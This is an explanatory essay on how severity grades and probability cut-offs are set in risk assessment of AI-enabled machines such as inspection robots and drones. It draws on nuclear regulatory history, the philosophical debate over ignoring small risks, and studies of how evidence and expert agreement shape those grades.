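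The team may also search less carefully after reading that the robot found nothing. Spahić and colleagues describe an experiment in which 70 people used a drone simulator and decided, as the weather changed, whether to do inspections themselves or rely on an autonomous drone. The experimenters could detect when participants trusted the drone too much or too little, and participants adjusted their behaviour. A platform operator could take the simpler precaution of withholding the robot's report until the team has finished its own.

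Sending the same robot back may not reveal a crack it missed before. Adelard points out that an AI component, like any software, gives the same output for the same input. A network that misses a crack because of its shape may therefore miss it on every visit. Repeat visits would help more if the misses were purely random, because a robot that missed one crack in ten would then miss the same crack on three visits in a row only once in 1,000 times.

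A second robot with the same software would have the same weakness. Developers could train the second robot's network on a different selection of the data, but Adelard warns that the effect of such changes is unpredictable. The two networks could also share a more basic flaw, such as incomplete requirements or mislabelled training images.

### Consequence and autonomy

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US sort AI systems on a chart with four regions, based partly on whether people have time to check the systems' output.

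| | AI helps people decide | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: operators may have more flexibility | Region 2: people may have less time to step in |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: people can check the output before using it | Region 4: people may not have time to check |

In region 4, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the effects of its failure.

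The inspection robot belongs in two regions. It walks autonomously, but a fall rarely does much harm, so its walking is in region 2 unless gas is present. Its inspection reports are in region 3 if an engineer can check them and a missed crack could kill someone. An operator who looked only at autonomy would concentrate on the walking and might neglect missed cracks, which have the higher grade.

When the robot reports a crack, someone goes to look at the pipe, but when it reports a sound pipe, nobody does, because even an engineer who could check may have no reason to. Suppose the robot examines 10,000 welds and reports cracks in 100. An engineer who checks those 100 will find the false alarms but none of the missed cracks, which are all among the other 9,900. The three regulators want a robust process for verifying any output in region 3, because an error that nobody notices could significantly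 affect safety. For the robot, that process has to include checking some of the welds it passed as sound.

A system in the lower-consequence regions can also cause harm indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that identifies which maintenance on a reactor's turbine can be skipped. Less maintenance could lead to more unnecessary turbine shutdowns, each of which can shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems. Analysts who traced the consequences only as far as the turbine would grade the system too low.

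The regulators do not quantify the risk in each region. They describe the upper half of the consequence scale as "could significantly impact safety", which is close to a test of conceivable harm, but elsewhere they take probability into account. For example, they suggest that if a robot replaces people who handle radioactive material in a glove box, the risk that the robot damages the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose for the workers.

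### Justifying a robot that will sometimes be wrong

Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can establish enough confidence in an AI component on its own. It expects operators to justify the whole system and show that its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Operators can argue that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that other safeguards prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. These arguments roughly match the robot's three roles.

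If the robot only gives advice, the operator can argue that its failures are tolerable. Adelard accepts this where a failure leads to "no plausible hazards", a phrase as open to argument as "credible". For AI that is not independent of a safety function, Adelard also describes a stricter test, in which the operator shows that the system is safe for every possible output.

The robot's movements could pass the stricter test if barriers confined it to an area where it could do no harm. Its reports can only be "cracked" or "sound", but a wrong "sound" is safe only if someone else would find the crack anyway. Even then, the operator has to show that the robot is worth having, because, as Adelard observes, a random number generator could also pass a test of this kind.

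When the robot replaces one of the teams, the operator relies on other safeguards. Automatic monitors are better at controlling the robot's movements than at checking its findings. A monitor can use location tracking to keep the robot out of forbidden areas. But conventional programs can't tell whether a pipe is sound, or the operator would use one instead of the network. A monitor can still check that the camera has enough light. Adelard advises against treating the network's confidence score as a probability, or relying heavily on software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

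Adelard considers it realistic for a person to approve the AI's key decisions in most nuclear uses. That person should be able to do the task without the AI, which is harder to ensure if the robot does all the inspections and staff lose practice. Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because people may start ignoring the robot and overlook a crack it has correctly reported.

If the robot is the only inspection, its operator has to justify using it mainly by its benefits, such as keeping inspectors away from radiation. Those benefits could be enough for a pipe that carries cooling water to an office. The case would be much harder to make for a pressure vessel, because its failure could kill several people and would be far more dangerous than sending a person to inspect it.

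For risk assessment, Adelard recommends first deciding what counts as part of the system. Analysts then model the system from several viewpoints, including the tasks people perform, and use prompts to look for ways each part could go wrong. They also decide when to repeat the analysis. For each kind of unwanted AI behaviour, they look for symptoms staff could notice, although a wrong but plausible answer may have none. If analysts counted only the walking robot as the system, they would find the risk of falls but leave out the inspection teams, even though the grade of a missed crack depends on those teams.

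### Two inspection drones

An analysis of a real design illustrates how easily the harm from a missed defect can be overlooked. In *Hazard analysis of aircraft inspection by drone assistant system using STPA*, Khail, Vidalie and Chopart (2025) studied a quadcopter called AIDA that helps pilots inspect an aircraft before a flight. Over three months, they identified 85 unsafe control actions and 327 scenarios that could lead to a loss. In some scenarios no part fails, for example when the drone follows an outdated flight plan. They also found two design flaws. The control desk lacked an interlock to make the operator validate the plan, and the drone had no software for updating its stored data after an inspection.

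Khail and colleagues linked flying too close to a person with injury, but they linked wrong or incomplete inspection results only with a failed mission and poorer operational performance. This is reasonable if the pilot still examines everything the drone examines. But one of AIDA's advantages is that it can reach high parts of the aircraft, and its tasks include locating ice. If the pilot can't see the top of the wing, the drone may be the only check there, and ice that it misses could cause a crash.

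Rothmund, Thieme and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Risk-Based Autonomy, with Applications to Contact-Based Drone Inspections*, simulated a drone that measures the thickness of metal by pressing an ultrasound probe against its surface, using a little gel each time. Sometimes the drone gets no reading, either because something is wrong with it or because the surface is dirty, rusty or uneven. It can't observe the cause directly, so it estimates the probability of each possible cause from the results so far. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, which Rothmund and colleagues express in minutes.

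| Action or event | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Normal measurement | 0.5 |
| Slower, safer measurement | 1 |
| Uncontrolled impact in a normal measurement | 20 |
| Uncontrolled impact in a safer measurement | 10 |
| Full maintenance | 60, spread over 30 measurements |
| Leaving a point unmeasured | 10 |

If both methods were equally likely to get a reading and to cause an impact, the safer one would be cheaper once the chance of an impact exceeded 5 per cent.

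In one simulation, the drone's ultrasound sensor was broken. The drone failed three times to get a reading at the first point and attributed this to the surface, which was the more probable cause at that stage. It failed three more times at the second point and once at the third, then requested maintenance. After the repair, it got a reading at the third point, inferred that the earlier surfaces had probably been fine, and went back to measure them. In another simulation, the drone couldn't make proper contact. Because each attempt could end in an impact, it tried only once at each of three points before requesting maintenance.

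Rothmund and colleagues chose the figures with ScoutDI, a drone company in which one of the researchers holds shares. They had little or no operating data to base the figures on. They also assumed that nobody is near the drone, so damage to the drone is the main loss. The model doesn't distinguish between severe and mild damage.

The penalty for an unmeasured point is ten minutes because a person would need that much extra time to inspect it. If there is no risk of impact, the drone should therefore attempt a measurement whenever its chance of success is above 5 per cent. If nobody would inspect the point afterwards, ten minutes would be much too low. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, the drone should try even if its chance of success is one in 1,000.

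The model assigns no penalty to a wrong reading. If the probe reported nine millimetres of steel where corrosion had left five, the drone would record a success and move on. A missing reading is safer because the operator can see the gap and send someone to check. The operator should not treat these gaps as random, though, because rust can stop the drone from getting a reading, and rusty metal is more likely to be dangerously thin.

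## How probable an outcome must be to count

The inspection robot's grades depended on an invented cut-off of one malfunction in 1,000. With a cut-off of one in 10,000, its fall on the stairs would have been graded serious instead of minor. Many standards use a word such as "probable" or "credible" instead of a figure, and organisations that assign numbers to such words choose very different numbers.

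### Numbers for "probable"

*MIL-STD-882E*, the current US military standard, defines levels of likelihood in words and gives example numbers in an appendix. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) compares the military levels with a NASA scale that rises in steps of 20 percentage points. Regulators who certify airliners use probabilities per flight hour. SLAC (1996), a particle accelerator laboratory in California, used probabilities per year to decide which accidents to analyse.

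| Scale | What counts as probable or likely | What counts as very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E*, example numbers | "Probable": at least 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10 | "Improbable": less than 1 in a million |
| NASA | "Likely": 40 to 60 per cent | "Not likely": less than 20 per cent |
| Airliner certification | "Probable": more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | "Extremely improbable": about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less |
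| SLAC | Likely to happen several times in the facility's life: more than 1 in 10 per year | "Incredible": less than 1 in a million per year |

A harm with a probability of 15 per cent is "not likely", the lowest level, on the NASA scale, but "frequent", the highest level, by the military's example numbers. The NASA scale might suit questions such as whether a project will miss its launch date, but it gives a one-in-ten chance of a death the same rating as a one-in-a-billion chance.

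The military's verbal definitions don't match its example probabilities well either. A "probable" accident "will occur several times in the life of an item", but its example probability is below one in ten. If that probability covers the item's whole life, the accident will usually not happen even once. If it is per year and the item lasts 30 years, the accident will happen up to three times on average. The Department of Defense lets each programme choose the unit, such as flight hours, miles or missile firings, and requires it to document any numerical definitions it uses.

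Organisations also differ in how they treat the least likely harms. SLAC left "incredible" events out of its accident analysis, describing them as events for which "a reasonable scenario is not conceivable". In effect, it excluded events for being improbable, since an engineer can easily conceive of an accident that happens once in two million years. The Department of Defense keeps such events in the analysis. It still counts an "improbable" death as a medium risk, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot move that risk to the level for hazards that no longer exist.

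### Per hour, per drone or per fleet

A probability also needs a unit. The mapping drone's invented figures gave two deaths per 100 million flight hours, which analysts can express in several ways:

| Unit | Deaths |
|---|---|
| One loss of control | 1 in 5,000 |
| One flight hour | 1 in 50 million |
| One drone that flies 500 hours a year, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same drone over a five-year life | 1 in 20,000 |
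| A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, per year | 0.2 |
| The same fleet over 30 years | 6 |

Using the military's example numbers, an analyst would call a fatal accident "improbable" in one flight hour and "remote" over one drone's life. Over the fleet's 30 years, it "will occur several times", which is the military's wording for "occasional". Because a death counts as catastrophic, the same drone's risk would be medium by the first measure, serious by the second and high by the third.

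The last two rows of the table are expected numbers of deaths, not probabilities. A small expected number is almost equal to the probability of at least one death, but six expected deaths can't be a probability. If fatal accidents happen independently and each kills one person, the fleet has an 18 per cent chance of at least one death in a year and a 63 per cent chance in five years. On the NASA scale, a death is therefore "not likely" within one year but "highly likely" within five.

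Different people need the probability in different units. Someone who lives under the drones' routes wants to know their own risk, which averages one in 50 million a year if ten million people share the total risk. The owner of a single drone may care about the risk over its lifetime, while a regulator is responsible for the risk from the whole fleet.

A severity grade uses the probability of an outcome per malfunction, so it doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. With a cut-off of one in 1,000, analysts would exclude death from the drone's grade, even though its operators should expect six deaths over 30 years. If the fleet grew a hundredfold, they should expect 600, but the grade would stay the same.

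A regulator could instead count any harm that would be expected to happen at least once across the fleet. Drones in the fleet lose control 1,000 times a year, or 30,000 times in 30 years, so the cut-off would be one in 30,000 and death would count. But this would make the grade depend on the failure rate again. If the manufacturer said that its drones lost control a tenth as often, the cut-off would rise to one in 3,000, and death would no longer count. To avoid this, the regulator could assume its own number of malfunctions, for example based on the highest failure rate it would tolerate.

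### Dividing up the outcomes

Suppose a pavement delivery robot that loses control can kill someone in three ways: by knocking down a pedestrian (probability 0.0005), pushing a cyclist into traffic (0.0004), or making a car swerve into a wall (0.0003). If the cut-off is 0.001 and analysts check each scenario separately, they will exclude all three. But the total probability that the robot kills someone is 0.0012, which is above the cut-off.

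Analysts could split the pedestrian's death further, by age, weather and street, until the probability of each fatal scenario was far below any cut-off. The grading rule prevents this by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as severe as the one in question.

Adding up the probabilities of outcomes doesn't help with scenarios that nobody has listed. If the analysts had missed the swerving car, their total would have been 0.0009 and they would have excluded death. The grade still depends on where one severity level ends and the next begins. On a scale whose top level starts at three deaths, crashes that kill two people add nothing to the probability of reaching that level.

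The grade also depends on how analysts group malfunctions. Suppose one in ten of the mapping drone's losses of control happens beside the motorway, where one in 500 kills someone, and the rest happen over fields, where nobody dies. The average is still 0.0002 deaths per loss of control, so with a cut-off of 0.001, death doesn't count. But if analysts grade losses of control beside the motorway separately, the probability of death is 0.002, which is above the cut-off, so the grade is fatal.

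Splitting a car fault into narrow driving situations can lower its letter grade. But it can't hide a danger that shows up in the average, because some situation must be at least as dangerous as the average.

### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators faced the same problems when they tried to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. In 1950, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed an uninhabited zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing three million kilowatts of heat, typical of a large modern plant, would have needed a radius of about 17 miles (28 kilometres).

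The rule assumed that a reactor had no containment building to hold in the radioactive material. *Making the accident hypothetical* (Goumri, 2022) recounts that the AEC's advisers began making exceptions in the mid-1950s for reactors that had one, because companies wanted to build them near the cities that used the electricity. In 1961 the AEC published guidelines based on the "maximum credible accident". Designers had to show that this accident would not have catastrophic consequences for the public. The guidelines used doses of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid to determine how much land to keep clear.

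Experts decided whether an accident was credible largely by counting failures. They generally considered an accident credible if a single equipment failure or human error could cause it. Some suggested treating an accident as incredible if it required more than three or four independent faults. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the guidelines, had admitted in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident. He also warned that nobody could be sure they had examined every possible accident.

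John Ablitt, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected in 1965 that one person may find an accident credible while another finds it utterly incredible, and that commercial pressure can influence both. Critchley (1984), in *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events*, replies that "credible" always referred to a shared engineering opinion, which teams of designers and safety assessors reached after debate, and not to personal belief. Debate makes a single eccentric judgement less likely, but it doesn't help if the whole profession makes the same mistake.

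The number of failures an accident requires is a poor guide to its probability, and the whole profession could easily make the mistake of relying on it. Suppose a pressure vessel bursts once in a million years. Judged by the number of failures, this accident could count as credible because it requires only one. Now suppose a minor fault occurs once a year, and each of four safety devices fails to respond one time in ten. If the devices fail independently, all four fail together about once in 10,000 years. That accident is 100 times as frequent as the burst vessel, but it would count as incredible because it requires five failures.

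### Farmer's alternative

In a 1967 paper, *Siting Criteria—A New Approach*, the British nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer argued that there was no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. Ordinary breakdowns can combine to cause an accident classed as incredible, and an accident classed as credible may be extremely improbable. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), Farmer wanted to analyse "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences".

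Farmer drew a graph with the size of a radioactive release on one axis and its frequency on the other, and added a line showing the highest acceptable frequency for each size. In a later account that Critchley quotes, he explained how he chose the line. He guessed that a release of 1,000 curies, a unit of radioactivity, might happen once in 1,000 reactor-years. For a release of a million curies, he arrived at a limit of once in ten million reactor-years.

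The larger release is 1,000 times the size of the smaller one but must be 10,000 times as rare. At these limits, a reactor would release an average of one curie a year in the smaller accidents and 0.1 curies a year in the larger ones. Farmer set a stricter limit on large releases because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

Analysts could set severity grades the same way, by lowering the cut-off as the harm gets worse. In the earlier chemical plant example, a fixed cut-off of one in 1,000 excluded a gas cloud that killed 1,000 people after one malfunction in 10,000. If the cut-off is one in 1,000 for a single death and falls as steeply as Farmer's line, it is one in ten million for 1,000 deaths, so the gas cloud counts.

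The result of applying Farmer's line still depends on how analysts divide up accidents. If they compare each accident with the line separately, 20 accidents that each release a million curies slightly less often than the limit would all pass, even though their combined frequency would be almost 20 times the limit. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warns against confusing such boundary lines with curves that show how probability is spread over different consequences. Lindell recommends plotting the probability that the consequences exceed each level, which doesn't depend on how accidents are divided.

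The AEC's staff tried another solution in a dispute over reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency. They informally aimed to keep the combined probability of all major accidents to one in a million, and allowed each type a tenth of that. This works if there are no more than ten types, but 30 types at their limits would total three in a million.

The staff also struggled to tell whether a reactor met the goal. All four reactor manufacturers said that a failed shutdown was not credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Wellock notes that confirming a probability of one in ten million would take generations of operating experience.

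Later events supported Farmer's objection. In 1975 a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen published a study of American reactors for the US government. It found that the most likely core meltdowns were those that followed several failures, the kind of accident that experts had considered incredible in the 1960s. Électricité de France had estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, but Rasmussen's figure was about 60 times as high. Four years later, a combination of technical failures and human errors melted nearly half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

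Rasmussen's study also had critics. In early 1979, shortly before Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of it. One of its best-known figures illustrates how much a probability depends on the description of the accident. Critchley breaks down the estimate for the worst possible accident as follows:

1/1,000 per year × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per year

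The first two numbers are the chance of an event that starts the accident and the chance that the safety systems then fail badly. The last two are the chance of the worst weather and the chance that the most densely populated area is exposed. Without the last two numbers, the probability of a bad breach of the safety systems is one in a million, 1,000 times as high. Anyone judging whether a serious accident is credible should use that figure, since a breach in ordinary weather could also kill people.

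Critchley, who still defended the maximum credible accident after Three Mile Island, calls such tiny probabilities "metaphysical". He thinks the predicted one-in-a-billion accident will never happen, but a catastrophe that the analysts didn't think of still could. He accepts calculation as an aid to engineering judgement but not as a replacement for it. He also suspects that Farmer's method appealed to people partly because it made reactors near cities look more acceptable. Farmer recalled that he had been working on where to put reactors in a crowded country. This possible motive is a reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't justify dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones.

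### The case against ignoring small risks

Philosophers have a more general version of this argument. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is so small that people may ignore it, or at least treat it quite differently from other risks. A probability cut-off for severity grades is a *de minimis* rule, because analysts disregard any outcome less probable than the cut-off.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that rational decision makers shouldn't use a probability threshold below which risks are ignored. They start from the philosopher Martin Peterson's criticism of several ways to set one. He objects that a specific number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1 in a million is negligible but one of 1.00001 in a million isn't. Using natural risks as the benchmark doesn't work either, because some of them, such as radon gas, are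 serious.

A third proposal is to ignore a risk if scientists could never tell whether it had harmed anyone. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an example with three substances, each of which adds half a percentage point to people's risk of death. If the risk was almost zero before, scientists can identify the victims. If it was already 10 per cent, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation, even though the substance is just as dangerous.

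Peterson concludes that the threshold is real but vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains. There are clear cases on both sides, and he considers a lifetime risk of one in a trillion clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even this risk is negligible depends on how many people face it. In a population of 100 million trillion, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would kill about 100 million people.

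A threshold therefore has to depend on context. Their main argument is that risks small enough to ignore individually can add up to a near certainty. Suppose that each of 10,000 drone firms has a one-in-2,000 chance of ever killing someone, and each ignores any chance below one in 1,000. Every firm would ignore its own risk, but together they should expect five deaths, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent.

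The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole population over time, which Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody can do. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to predict its long-term effects and the other chemicals that companies will introduce later, even though a threshold is supposed to save effort.

This objection is strong against letting each firm choose its own cut-off, but less convincing against a regulator who sets a limit for the whole fleet, gives each firm a share, and reduces the shares as the fleet grows. The regulator would sometimes be wrong but could correct the figures. Lundgren and Stefánsson could reply that the right limit for drones also depends on all the other risks people face, which the regulator would still have to guess.

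Their second argument applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose a town is choosing between two playground paints that differ only in their health risks. One is harmless, and the other could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good. But the harmless paint is never worse and is sometimes better, so the town should choose it.

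Severity grades have the same weakness. With a probability cut-off of 0.001, two drones can get the same grade even if a loss of control has a 0.0009 probability of killing someone with one drone and no chance of doing so with the other. The cut-off does no harm if people use the grade to decide how much evidence to demand and still compare the remaining risks when they choose a design.

### A defence of ignoring them

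The philosopher Martin Smith (2022) thinks people are often right to ignore small risks. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, he gives the example of someone who drives to the shops for a missing ingredient. The driver knows that a fatal accident is possible but doesn't weigh it against the meal.

Standard decision theory does not allow this. Like a calculation of expected harm, it includes every possible outcome, so an extreme one can dominate the total however improbable it is. In another of Smith's examples, a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions of people. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. By this calculation, the victim should hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

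If a safety panel graded machines by expected harm, anyone who could imagine a sufficiently terrible accident could dominate the discussion, even with no evidence for it.

One solution is to drop every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate as usual. But Smith accepts that this rule depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 15,000, and a house has a one-in-20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos, but never both. The rule lets a buyer ignore asbestos if they consider each type separately, but not if they consider the two together, because the combined chance is one in 10,000.

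Adding up the outcomes, as in the grading rule, solves this for asbestos. It is harder to apply to decisions in general, because outcomes don't always have an agreed order of severity. A rule that drops each outcome below a probability threshold also fails completely if the outcomes are defined narrowly enough. If a drone is equally likely to land on any of 20,000 patches of ground, each patch is below the threshold, so the rule would drop every place the drone could land.

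Smith therefore replaces the probability threshold with a test of how abnormal an outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour needs one, such as a breakdown, but a poker opponent's unusually good hand can be put down to luck. People may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, and they weigh the others by probability as before. Finding either type of asbestos is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type, so treating the two types as separate outcomes makes no difference.

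Smith's test would change which drone accidents count. If a drone is falling at random over a park, no special explanation is needed for it to hit a person rather than the grass beside them, so the test would probably require analysts to consider a death, even if its probability was one in 5,000. If the drone had a parachute and a separate system to steer it away from people, a death might need two special explanations, and analysts might be able to ignore it.

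Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) respond in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* that abnormal harms can be common, severe or cheap to prevent. Addison's disease, a hormone disorder, is abnormal and can kill, but doctors can treat it fairly cheaply. Extremely high radon levels are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels, so the test could lead people to ignore the worst cases. The playground paint is also a problem for Smith if the children's condition is abnormal enough.

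Smith has partial answers to these objections. His theory permits people to ignore a small risk but doesn't require it, so the town may still choose the harmless paint. But it also allows the town to choose the other paint for no reason. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to the objections and outlines ways to modify the theory.

Two other defenders, the risk researchers Aven and Seif, consider the de minimis principle useful for handling risk in practice even if it isn't part of an ideal theory. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* A safety panel has limited time, and each far-fetched accident it investigates leaves less time for other accidents. But if the panel can remove a far-fetched danger for almost nothing, for example by rounding off a drone's sharp edge, making the change may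 take less time than arguing about whether the danger is probable enough to count.

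## What evidence and whose judgement decide what is probable

A cut-off helps only if analysts can tell which side of it an outcome falls on. With a cut-off of one in 1,000, they need to know whether one in 500 of the mapping drone's losses of control kills someone, or one in 5,000. They can check accident records, crash tests, simulations and data from machines in use. For a new AI-enabled system, these sources often leave large gaps, which experts fill with estimates.

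### Where the probabilities come from

Accident records show actual harm, but they can overstate how often malfunctions cause it, because people report injuries more reliably than harmless malfunctions. Suppose 1,000 drones lose control and 15 of them injure someone. If operators report every injury but only a tenth of the other 985 cases, the records contain about 113 losses of control, and the chance of injury appears to be about 13 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. Regulators who use the records for grading therefore need reports of harmless malfunctions too.

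A short record can also make a failure look milder than it is. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared predictions by two English hospital teams with incident reports. The teams had listed possible failures in giving patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and scored each one's severity out of ten. Thirteen reported incidents matched failures on the lists. Staff had recorded no harm or minor harm in every incident, but the teams had mostly scored the matching failures 5 to 7, and had scored three of them 8, meaning a major injury.

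Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have presumed the worst, while the staff who reported an incident had seen what happened to the patient. But 13 mild incidents are weak evidence that the teams were wrong. If each incident had a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm, there would be a 25 per cent chance that none would.

Crash and injury tests can measure how severe an impact would be without waiting for an accident. For example, a manufacturer can fly a drone into a dummy's head. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network was steering, so it remains valid when the software changes. But it doesn't show how often the drone hits anyone, and it applies only to the speeds and angles tested.

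Simulations can cover thousands of situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but their results depend on assumptions about how machines and people behave. Two of Nguyen and colleagues' four predictions for a robot arm, for example, were about ten times too low even in their own simulator. An error of that size can move an outcome across a cut-off. A neural network may also recognise every simulated pedestrian but miss a real one in the rain.

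Data from machines in normal use include many malfunctions that hurt nobody, but someone has to decide what happened in each case. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of automatic emergency braking, and all three gave the same rating in just over two-thirds of cases. They saw only overhead replays that showed the vehicles as boxes. The paper suggests that video from the driver's position could improve agreement. A company that doesn't store such video may be unable to tell later whether its cars braked for a good reason.

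Engineers can also use these data to correct their early estimates. In BMW's method, they provisionally assign each hazardous situation a share of the total acceptable risk. Werling and colleagues expect engineers to reallocate these shares as they learn how well the system performs, and to support the figures with data, especially for high-risk situations.

### Ruling out a one-in-1,000 outcome

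Suppose a drone has lost control many times without seriously injuring anyone. If the probability of a serious injury is p, the chance of n losses of control in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a probability of one in 1,000 or more with 95 per cent confidence, analysts need enough cases to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 losses of control without a serious injury. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces to a discussion in 1975. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, or one in 1,000 for 3,000 patients.

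In the earlier example, drones lose control once per 10,000 flight hours. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would take three years to produce 3,000 cases. If the drones were ten times as reliable, collecting that many would take 30 years, because fewer malfunctions provide less evidence about their effects. A small firm with 200 harmless cases could rule out only probabilities of harm above about 1.5 per cent per malfunction.

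If one of the malfunctions causes a serious injury, analysts need about 4,740 cases instead of 2,995. For the hospital linen robot, which broke one person's hip in 1,000 malfunctions, the same method gives an upper limit of about one in 210 for the probability of a broken hip. A hospital with a cut-off of one in 100 could exclude broken hips from the grade. With a cut-off of one in 500, the observed rate would be low enough, but the hospital couldn't be confident that the true probability was below the cut-off.

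*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that there was none. A visitor bruised by the linen robot may go home without telling anyone. The conditions in which the evidence was gathered matter too, since 3,000 harmless crashes on farmland are poor evidence about crashes in a town.

Few firms can wait for 3,000 malfunctions, but they can often estimate the probability of each step from malfunction to injury separately. Suppose population maps show that a falling drone hits someone at most once in 200 losses of control. If the manufacturer then runs 30 representative impact tests without a serious injury, it can rule out a probability of serious injury above about 10 per cent per impact. Multiplying the two gives at most one serious injury in 2,000 losses of control, which is below the cut-off. This assumes that the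 drone loses control over places as empty as the maps suggest, which would be false if its neural network failed mainly near buildings.

### When the model or its surroundings change

Past frequencies are useful only if future malfunctions resemble past ones. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software failures are systematic rather than random, meaning that they have a definite cause, which remains until someone changes the design. How often software fails therefore depends on how often it meets the conditions that make it fail. The current US military standard, quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, states that the probability of a single software function failing cannot be determined from historical data.

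A developer can also replace the network in every drone overnight. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* points out that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against the same failure across a whole fleet. Identical copies of a network don't have that protection. If the drone firm updates its network every three months and restarts its count each time, it will see about 250 losses of control per version. Even if none of them caused a serious injury, the firm could rule out only probabilities above 1.2 per cent that a loss of control would cause one.

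After an update, the firm can still use its old crash tests and population maps, because the update doesn't change the drone's weight or the number of people in a field. It needs new data on how the drone fails. The old network may have detected that the drone was lost and landed it, while the new one may fly it into a wall without detecting a problem.

An update can also make a system more reliable but raise its severity grade. Suppose a vision system makes 1,000 errors a year, ten of which hurt someone, and an update removes 900 of the harmless errors. The system still hurts ten people a year, but the probability that an error hurts someone has risen from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If outcomes count as probable above 5 per cent, injury now counts towards the grade. A manager who cared only about the grade would have a reason to keep the harmless errors. Analysts can avoid mistaking the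 higher grade for an increase in harm by checking the number of injuries as well.

Even without an update, a system's surroundings may change. Developers usually test a network on examples held back from training, but these nearly always come from the same collection as the training data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* reports that image-recognition networks get worse gradually as their inputs become less like the training data. A drone trained on summer fields might therefore make more mistakes as autumn goes on, without any sudden failure to alert its operator.

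### How far experts agree

Where data are missing, the grade can depend on which experts assign it. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested this with 12 people experienced in car safety assessments. Three groups of four graded two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel. In one, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes for no reason.

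The participants had four 25-minute rounds, and the organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third. Before the third round, the organisers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability from details such as speed and distance. The table shows the integrity levels the groups chose, from QM (no special level) up to D.

| Round | Rules provided | Pod hits someone | Pod brakes for no reason |
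|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A from all three groups |

All three groups gave the same letter grade only once, for unwanted braking in the last round. Even then, one group had rated the injuries S2 and the others S1, and their grades matched only because they also disagreed about exposure or controllability.

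Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rule for exposure because they expected every group to choose the highest class, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings. Participants attributed their disagreements to differences in experience, training and culture. They also made different assumptions about details that the rules left out, such as whether the collision was from the front or the side. The workshop was small and gave participants limited information about the hazards, so teams on real projects may agree more often.

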